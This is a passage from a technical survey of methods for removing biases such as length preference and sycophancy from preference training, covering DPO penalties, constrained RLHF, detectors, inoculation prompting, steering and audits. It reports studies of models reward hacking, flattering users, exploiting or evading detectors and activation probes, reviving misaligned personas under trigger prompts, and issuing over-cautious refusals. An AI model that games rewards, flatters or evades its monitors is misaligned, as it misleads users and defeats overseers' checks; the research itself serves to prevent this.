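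Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF and on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Chosen responses were about 5% longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in the Reddit dataset, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The penalty removed most of the extra length. At the same β, it did not change by a statistically significant amount how often GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than the dataset's chosen ones, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

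Raising β also shortens answers, but it limits useful changes too. Park and colleagues compared runs with the same average length. Those with a length penalty and a small β had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF, and nearly 15% higher on the summaries, than ordinary DPO with a large β.

Stopping early would not have solved the problem. In one HH-RLHF run, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at the same point. The run with a length penalty kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

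The reward implied by each DPO policy showed little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset. On responses the policy wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in this reward, even for policies trained with the penalty. Some of that correlation probably arises because the implied reward adds up log-probability ratios over tokens. These ratios are positive on average for a policy's own responses, so longer responses tend to have larger totals.

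The gain from the penalty was smaller in later tests. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tuned DPO with and without the penalty on four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and found that the penalty changed the length-adjusted win rate by between −0.6 and +2.3 percentage points. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss calculates a response's likelihood, so that length affects it less, and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

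### Averaging over tokens

SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token as the implied reward:

loss = −E[ log σ( (β/|chosen|) · log π(chosen|x) − (β/|rejected|) · log π(rejected|x) − γ ) ]

In this formula, β only scales the reward and does not weight a KL penalty. The margin γ is the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's.

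Averaging matters because a response's total log-probability falls with every token. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1, the chosen response has 200 tokens, and the rejected response has 100. The totals are −200 and −100, so training on totals would have to close a gap of 100 before the chosen response scored higher, and it would raise the probability of long chosen responses especially strongly. The averages are both −1, so neither response starts with an advantage.

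Removing the averaging from SimPO lowered the length-adjusted win rate of one Mistral model from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because dividing by the reference policy's probability cancels some of the effect of length.

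Averaging corrects this side effect of the arithmetic, but it can't remove a preference for length from the labels. Meng and colleagues found that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter, despite the higher correlation. SimPO shortened the answers of a Llama 3 model by 4% but lengthened those of a Gemma 2 model by 17%. Meng and colleagues also note that without a KL penalty, a policy could reach a low loss while its answers degenerate, although they did not see this in carefully tuned runs.

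### Setting a limit instead of a price

A fixed penalty sets the price of a property and leaves its final level open. A constraint sets the level:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[g(x, y)] ≤ limit

To enforce the limit, training uses a penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it as the policy changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured level − limit))

The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. η sets the size of the adjustment. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for rewards that must reach a minimum.

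In the agreement example, let the limit be 20%, with β = 0.25 and η = 1. Suppose for simplicity that the policy reaches its optimum before each update:

| Multiplier | Agreement | Excess over the limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 0.449 | 0.449 |
| 0.449 | 23.5% | 0.035 | 0.484 |
| 0.484 | 21.1% | 0.011 | 0.494 |

The multiplier approaches 0.5, and a fixed penalty of 0.5 would lead to the same policy. But the developer would have to know that number in advance, and it would have to remain correct as the prompts changed. If new prompts widened the score gap from 0.5 to 0.8, agreement under the fixed penalty would rise to 45%. If the gap shrank to 0.2, agreement would fall to 7%, and the policy would give up reward to stay further below the limit than necessary. A multiplier would rise in the first case and fall in the second.

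Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to preference training in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. Comparisons alone can't set a limit on cost, because the Bradley–Terry model only scores responses relative to one another. So they also used labels marking each response as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to put the boundary between the two at zero.

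Their multiplier changed gradually. In the third round of training it started at 1, and the limit on average cost was −3. An average cost of −1, which is 2 above that limit, would have raised the multiplier to about 1.08 in one update. The researchers also divided the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier shifted the balance towards safety without making the updates larger overall.

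After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B. Each round also added new data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the best ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the multiplier. This is somewhat surprising, since in theory some fixed weight should match the constrained optimum. Perhaps the right weight was not among the seven, or perhaps varying the weight during training helps.

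More recent work supports adjusting the weight. *CAPO* (2026) found that fixed weights did not reliably keep AI agents within their limits, either when searching for better prompts or when training the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds multipliers to GRPO. But adjusting the weight complicates training, because the policy and the multiplier keep changing in response to each other. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

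A limit on average cost can also allow very bad responses. If nine responses have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues first required every response to meet the limit, then limited the average instead because the stricter version was hard to train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and adds a constraint that should hold with high probability. Another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

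### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty for sycophancy from a limit of this kind. On prompts where the user is wrong, the trained policy may agree no more often than the reference policy does. Many policies meet this condition, including one that never agrees with anybody. To keep as much as possible of what the reward taught, they looked for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum, π_opt:

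minimise KL(π ‖ π_opt), subject to E_π[g] ≤ p

Here g is 1 for agreeing responses and 0 for correcting ones, and p is the reference policy's rate of agreement. If π_opt already meets the limit, it is the answer. Otherwise, adding a multiplier η for the limit gives a policy proportional to π_opt · exp(−η · g). Since π_opt is itself proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), setting λ = β · η gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · g(x, y)) / β)

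This is what ordinary training would produce if every agreeing response lost λ points. To find λ, recall that M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. With the penalty, the two groups have total probabilities proportional to p · M₁ · exp(−λ/β) and (1 − p) · M₀. Agreement returns to p when M₁ · exp(−λ/β) equals M₀, so

λ = max(0, β · log(M₁/M₀))

With a constant score gap of 0.5, M₁/M₀ is exp(0.5/β), so the penalty is 0.5 for any β. This penalty returns agreement to 20% and is the value the multiplier approached in the table. It is the same for every agreeing response, so it doesn't change how the policy chooses among agreeing responses or among correcting ones.

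The right penalty usually depends on β, because the two groups' scores seldom differ by a constant. In the earlier example that mixed plausible agreement with occasional blatant flattery, agreement became more common even though it scored lower on average. A developer who looked only at the average scores would not have applied a penalty, but the formula gives one of 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 0.25.

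The limit prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. Before its preference training, OLMo 3 already gave way to nearly every objection that named a wrong option, and it could continue to do so under this limit. A developer can set a lower limit, but this requires a larger penalty. In the constant-gap example, reducing agreement from 20% to 10% takes a penalty of 0.70 at β = 0.25, or 1.31 at β = 1.

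Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes too much computation at scale, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty, shared by all prompts where the user is wrong, that keeps the average rate of agreement at the reference policy's level. Rates on individual prompts can still change a lot. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time on each of two prompts, and agreeing scores one point more than disagreeing on the first prompt and the same on the second. At β = 0.25, a shared penalty of about 0.77 keeps the average at 20%, but the trained policy agrees 39% of the time on the first prompt and 1% on the second.

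Shapira and colleagues did not test either version in training. They cite the probe experiment by Papadatos and Freedman as support for the shared penalty. That experiment used only best-of-N and did not set the penalty from a limit on agreement, so it doesn't show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more quality than a cruder one.

### When the detector is wrong

A program can count tokens exactly, but even an exact length penalty may push the policy towards another property, such as confidence. Penalising agreement or harm requires a detector, which makes mistakes. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply their beliefs, and that a detector can have difficulty telling a neutral answer from a soft endorsement. Optimisation then favours agreeing responses that the detector misses, because they receive the reward for agreement without the penalty.

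A detector that seems accurate before training can fail badly afterwards. Suppose it misses one in ten of the agreeing responses in the constant-gap example and makes no other mistakes. Training at β = 0.25 with a multiplier would stop raising the penalty once detected agreement reached 20%, but true agreement would then be 32%, or 66% at β = 0.125. A larger penalty doesn't help much, because it affects only the responses that the detector catches. With a fixed penalty of 1 at β = 0.25, detected agreement falls to 2.5% but true agreement is still 18%, so the detector now misses 86% of agreeing responses.

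A detector can also penalise the wrong responses. Papadatos and Freedman note that a probe trained only on opinion questions learns to treat any agreement as sycophantic. They therefore added questions with known answers and labelled agreement with a correct user as not sycophantic. The finished probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly, but those examples came from the same datasets as its training data, not from a policy trained to avoid its penalty.

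*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested training against probes that read the activations of the model being trained. The model could therefore evade the probes by changing its internal representations without changing its behaviour. It partly did so under supervised fine-tuning, but the probes remained usable under DPO. This may be because DPO used the probes to decide which responses to prefer, while the fine-tuning loss penalised the activations directly. The policy cannot evade a probe this way if the probe reads a separate, frozen reward model, as in Papadatos and Freedman's work, but it can still find wording that the probe misjudges.

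Retraining the detector on the policy's latest responses is the best-supported remedy, and it kept probes usable in the toxicity experiments. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, using fresh responses and, from the second round, prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The cost model's accuracy at separating safe from unsafe responses was 95.6% in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The test data also changed, so the drop doesn't measure how much a single detector deteriorates, but it does suggest that the remaining cases were harder. Retraining also requires reliable new labels, since the new detector won't learn to flag soft endorsement if the labellers overlook it.

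Combining several detectors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second detector in the example also missed one in ten agreeing responses, and the penalty applied whenever either detector flagged a response. If the two detectors' misses were independent, true agreement at β = 0.25 would be 21% instead of 32%. If both missed the same responses, it would stay at 32%. In the toxicity experiments, several probes were only marginally better than one, possibly because their mistakes overlapped.

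A developer can also stop training when the detector becomes unreliable, but can't tell from the detector's own readings when that happens. People, or a detector not used in training, have to check a sample of the policy's new responses at intervals. If they find that the rate of agreement is steady or rising while the training detector's readings show a fall, the policy is probably exploiting the detector. The developer can then return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain the detector on the responses it missed.

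## Prompts and activation vectors that account for the property during training

A penalty on flattery requires a detector that recognises flattery in individual responses. A developer can do without a detector by leaving the flattering responses in the training data and, during training, either prompting the model to flatter or adding a vector to its activations that makes it flatter. The weights then need to change less to match the data. After training, the developer removes the prompt or vector, and the model should flatter less than it would have after ordinary training.

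### Asking for the undesired property

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts by adding an instruction to show the undesired property. The responses stay the same, and the instruction is absent when people use the model. Two groups proposed the method in 2025, and both tested it on supervised fine-tuning.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the technique on sycophancy with Gemma 2B Instruct. In their training data, a user proposes a greatest common divisor, such as 32 for 192 and 160, and asks whether it is right. The response praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the steps. The user is always right, so a model can learn to agree without checking. The researchers added "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to each training prompt, fine-tuned the model, and tested it without that sentence on prompts where the user's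 answer was wrong.

Most instructions of this kind made the model agree with wrong answers less often, but also slightly reduced its accuracy on the divisor problems. Training the model normally and then warning it at test time that the user might be wrong had only a minor effect. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but the model kept agreeing with wrong answers.

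The method also worked on other faults. Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although every training example hard-coded the answer. They also trained Llama 3 8B on a set of restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. The best prompt, which described this correlation, recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost when the correlation was reversed. Using inoculation prompts on data without the fault did not significantly reduce task performance, though it weakened general instruction-following in one case.

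Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced these answers for three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for three 6.9-billion-parameter models, whose rates of emergent misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

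### How much is left to learn

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of the effect:

change under ordinary prompts = k · (level in the data − level under the instruction before training)

The factor k is the share of the change learned under the instruction that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and the training data would teach it to do so 90% of the time. If the instruction already produces 80% agreement, training adds only 10 points. With k = 1, the model then agrees 30% of the time under ordinary prompts. If the instruction instead produces 95% agreement, training lowers agreement by 5 points, and the model ends at 15%.

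Instructions that elicit the property strongly should therefore be best at preventing the model from learning it, so a developer can compare candidates before training. In four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the property and how well it prevented it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But three instructions elicited sycophancy strongly and still protected poorly against it. Some properties are also hard to elicit. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for bad medical advice or general malice often failed to elicit them, possibly because the models refused.

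The formula also applies to wanted traits, and predicts that the model will learn less of them when the instruction already elicits them. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful. This kept the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy, because playful responses tend to be empathetic and the instruction had already elicited both. When playfulness was the wanted trait and brevity the unwanted one, the model learned almost as much playfulness as in ordinary training and almost none of the brevity. Training an assistant to be warm without flattering is probably closer to the first case.

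### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it learns from, so an instruction to flatter would put more flattery into the training data. Recontextualisation avoids this by using two prompts. The model writes a response y to the ordinary prompt x, and the developer scores it. The update then treats y as a response to a more permissive prompt x′.

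Let x be the knuckle question and x′ the same question with "Agree with the user." added. Suppose the policy agrees 20% of the time under x and 80% under x′. If training imitates a high-scoring response that agrees, it raises the log-odds of agreement with strength 1 − p, where p is the current probability of agreement. This strength is 0.8 under x and 0.2 under x′.

Algorithms that also push down low-scoring responses don't automatically produce this reduction. Suppose agreeing responses score one point higher, and the algorithm subtracts the average score before each update. The agreeing responses then have an advantage of +0.8 and the correcting ones −0.2. The average push towards agreement is 0.16 whether the update uses x or x′, because penalising the correcting responses has a larger effect under x′. At this first step, the benefit has to come from the change carrying over only partly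 from the permissive prompt to ordinary ones. Tan and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning experiments by Azarbal and colleagues (2025) in which recontextualisation reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards.

DPO involves a similar choice. If both the policy and the reference policy receive the added instruction, its effect cancels out of the implied reward, and every pair starts with its usual weight of 0.5. If only the policy receives it, the agreement it produces counts towards the level needed to fit the labels. In the earlier example where training raised agreement from 20% to 65%, an instruction that already produced 65% would leave nothing to learn on average. This follows from the loss function and does not show how much the learned behaviour would carry over between prompts in a real model.

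### Results from reinforcement learning

The reinforcement-learning experiments mostly concern reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model learned to cheat in nearly every attempt and became more willing to misbehave in other ways, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. Adding a statement that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case kept misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. The model trained with this statement still cheated during training, so the statement only stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. Jose and Stastny describe an earlier result from Anthropic's training environments the same way.

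In a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation brought no measurable benefit. But misalignment was rare on most of the tests and the error bars were fairly wide, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

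Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt (0.25 to 0.36).

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a more direct way to protect ordinary behaviour. The policy learns under a task-specific prompt, while a penalty keeps its responses under the default prompt close to the reference policy's. Without this penalty, the model cheated on 49.8% of coding tasks under the training prompt. Adding it reduced cheating to almost zero under all four prompts tested and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. A larger ordinary KL penalty also suppressed cheating, but accuracy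 stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

### Adding the property to the activations

Preventative steering supplies the property through the model's activations instead of its prompt. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared it with inoculation, using a procedure from Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025). One set of instructions makes the model show a trait and another makes it show the opposite. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of responses, much like the directions that Fein and colleagues removed from reward models. During fine-tuning, the developer adds this vector to the activations h at one layer:

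h_new = h + ε · v

The strength ε stays fixed while the weights change, and the developer removes the vector after training.

As a simplified example, suppose the model's activation along a sycophancy vector is 1 and the value that best fits the training data is 3. Ordinary training would raise the activation by 2. If the developer adds 2 along the vector during training, the model's own activation stays at 1. If the developer adds 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the model's own activation to −1. In that case, the model should be less sycophantic than it was before training once the developer removes the vector.

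Grant and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mainly with responses written to be "evil". To measure how much each method weakened a harmless trait, they also trained on a version of the data written entirely in capitals. They chose settings at which the two methods weakened this trait about equally.

| Measure | No protection | Inoculation | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
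| "Evil" score after training, out of 100 | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Capital letters learned | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Loss on the data before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Training signal along the vector (positive strengthens the trait) | +0.012 | +0.002 | −0.021 |

Stronger settings removed nearly all of the "evil" behaviour but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. On sycophancy data, inoculation with a single fixed prompt lowered the score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while drawing at random from three prompts lowered it only to 41.1. Steering with a sycophancy vector at moderate strength gave a score of 56.2.

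Steering is clearly better than inoculation when the model already has the trait. When an "evil" model was trained further on "evil" data, steering lowered its score by 61 points relative to unprotected training, and inoculation lowered it by 0.7. On a moderately "evil" model, a single fixed prompt lowered the score by 4.8 points and steering by 28.2. This matters for a model like OLMo 3, which already gave way to users before its preference training.

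Steering seems to preserve general ability, but it can change safety behaviour. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as steering strength increased, whether the trait was sycophancy or hallucination. Sycophancy fell only partly, to between 28% and 76% at the highest strength. In the 14-billion-parameter model, compliance with one set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%, while another safety benchmark improved. Each figure comes from a single run.

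These steering results come from supervised fine-tuning. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors within GRPO, but to make a behaviour controllable rather than to keep the model from learning it.

### Why it works

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the property less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. As evidence, they taught a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capitals worked less well. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation lowers the loss on the training data, as this explanation predicts.

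Steering fits this explanation less well, because its protection kept improving at strengths where it raised the loss. This was apparently because training had begun to push against the trait. When the researchers forced the training signal to oppose the "evil" vector, without any steering, the score after one pass through the data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. But removing that part of the signal during steering weakened the protection without eliminating it, so training's push against the trait can't be the whole explanation.

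Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, propose a different mechanism for part of the effect. A model may learn to show its new traits only when the prompt contains a pattern from training. Any fixed pattern could do this, whatever it means, and would make wanted traits conditional along with unwanted ones. Removing the inoculation prompt at test time also removes the pattern, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the two mechanisms.

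The prompt's meaning clearly matters in some settings. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, neutral and random prompts left at least 95% of the "evil" behaviour in place. But changing the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) removed most of what remained after inoculation or steering. Both mechanisms probably contribute. A useful control is to try an unrelated prompt of the same form and check whether the wanted trait also declines.

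### When the property comes back

If a model has learned to show a property under certain prompts, similar prompts can bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. When trained without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time on questions in a format from the training data. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so under an empty system prompt, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

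Ordinary wording can have the same effect. Models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the prompt had no such effect on the original model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity to the training context in the model's activations is a better predictor of which prompts revive a behaviour than similarity in wording. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that searching for similar phrases will miss some triggers.

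Training on the model's own responses reduces the problem in some models. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Related and opposite prompts produced no misaligned answers. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead inoculates only the examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives the clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions. This is meant to narrow the set of triggers and preserve wanted traits, but the developer has to know which examples are clean.

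Another approach makes the trigger harder for users to reach. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a newly trained token and removed the token at deployment. This worked on reward hacking but failed on sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis indicates that even where the method worked, it hid the behaviour rather than deleting it.

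Sycophancy may be harder because a model that stops agreeing still has to give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely produced genuine corrections on a version of the divisor task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts. In the original divisor data, the user was never wrong, so the responses contained no corrections for the model to learn from. The developer also has to know which behaviour to describe, and a prompt that asked for praise did not protect against agreement.

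## Testing whether a bias was removed or moved elsewhere

A correction can miss a related property or even make it more common. Suppose a policy corrects the belief about knuckle cracking and then adds that the studies were few and small. A length penalty lowers the reward for including that caveat. If the policy drops it, the answer is shorter but sounds more certain than the evidence justifies.

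Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for when removing one bias from a reward shifts optimisation onto another, correlated bias. They cite a precedent from image recognition, where suppressing one misleading cue made models rely more on another.

The usual test can't detect whether a bias was removed or moved elsewhere. Developers estimate a correction on a fixed set of responses, such as a reward-model benchmark (the audit distribution), and confirm on similar responses that the reward no longer favours length. Training then changes which responses the policy produces, and in this policy-induced distribution, length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

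### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in actual training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the responses, and the researchers subtracted a length penalty:

reward = score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. After 600 steps, it measured response length on new prompts and accuracy on two knowledge tests. MMLU requires the letter of the right option, while TriviaQA requires an answer in the model's own words. The model also stated a probability that each TriviaQA answer was correct.

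| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after a challenge | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the penalty, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 to 43 points. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes and called the penalty a success.

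Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the damage is uncertain because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% at λ = 0. The changes at λ = 4 are too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that optimisation shifted to confidence. The gap grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model scored confidence more highly on the new responses, or whether the policy refused more questions. The policy may have learned to answer with less working, which could lower accuracy even if the reward did not depend on confidence. The experiment also covered only one policy, one reward model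 and one set of training prompts.

Sycophancy did not change reliably, although there was some reason to expect it to rise. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's conduct were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. The challenge test doesn't show whether this happened, because it measures a different behaviour, whether a model abandons a correct answer.

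The property that replaces the original bias may also vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three other models and found over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues did not compare how often these refusals occurred with and without the penalty.

### Five outcomes of one correction

A version of Lamparth and colleagues' linear example shows that a correction's success depends partly on the reference policy. Suppose a reward model adds up standardised scores for length, confidence and quality, but the developer cares only about quality. The correction subtracts the length score. The three scores are uncorrelated in the audit responses, so the audit correctly shows that the reward's weight on length has fallen from 1 to 0 and that its other weights haven't changed.

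In the reference policy's responses, length may correlate with the other two scores. If the scores are normally distributed, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated with each other, the correction changes the optimised policy's averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

At β = 1, average length falls by 1 whatever the correlations are. The other two averages can move in several ways:

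| Outcome | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with side effects | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the substitution case, this reference policy's confident responses tend to be short, so the original reward for length held confidence down. Removing that reward lets confidence rise. Quality falls because this policy's longer responses tend to be better.

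Lamparth and colleagues also call it substitution when quality stays the same and another undesired property changes. Their definition includes decreases, so a correction that left quality unchanged and also reduced flattery would get the same label. A developer should therefore report whether each property increased or decreased, along with the label.

### What an audit can establish

Lamparth and colleagues use cases like these to prove an impossibility theorem. For any β, they construct four reference policies for which the same reward model and the same correction lead to four different outcomes: success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. The audit responses and their scores are identical in all four cases, so every test based on them gives the same result. This remains true even if the tester knows the true quality of every audit response or adds more prompts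 or properties to the audit.

The proof assumes linear rewards, roughly normal features, and that each policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. It also assumes that the audit responses follow a different distribution from the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy and the tester knows β, the tester can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each response by exp(r/β). That estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

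The theorem rules out an audit that works for every reference policy, but audits can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. An audit is therefore a reasonable way to discard poor reward models, but passing one doesn't guarantee that a reward model is good.

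A matching theorem gives a sufficient test, which compares a policy optimised for the original reward with one optimised for the corrected reward. A tester who knows the average true quality and the average level of every undesired property under both policies can determine the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those averages define the outcomes. The test is hard to apply because developers have neither a perfect measure of quality nor a complete list of undesired properties. It also works for DPO, because comparing two policies doesn't require a separate reward model.

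### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections on five reward models. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the part of the score that length predicts. Fein and colleagues' method removes a length direction from the model's activations. Fein and Lamparth worked on both this method and the re-test. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 512 chat prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each reward model then selected the highest-scoring response to each prompt, with and without each correction.

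On the chat prompts, calibration passed the usual audit, which pools all responses. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Pooling can produce this result because different prompts need answers of different lengths. Suppose short factual answers have 50 words and score 2, while essays have 500 words and score 5. Longer responses then score higher overall, even if length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend would penalise the longer answers to every prompt. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before estimating the correction.

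The table gives the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts. The win rate is how often the response picked with the correction beat the one picked without it, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
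| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the chat prompts, but favoured longer answers to the mathematics problems more strongly than before. On the mathematics problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's selections from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

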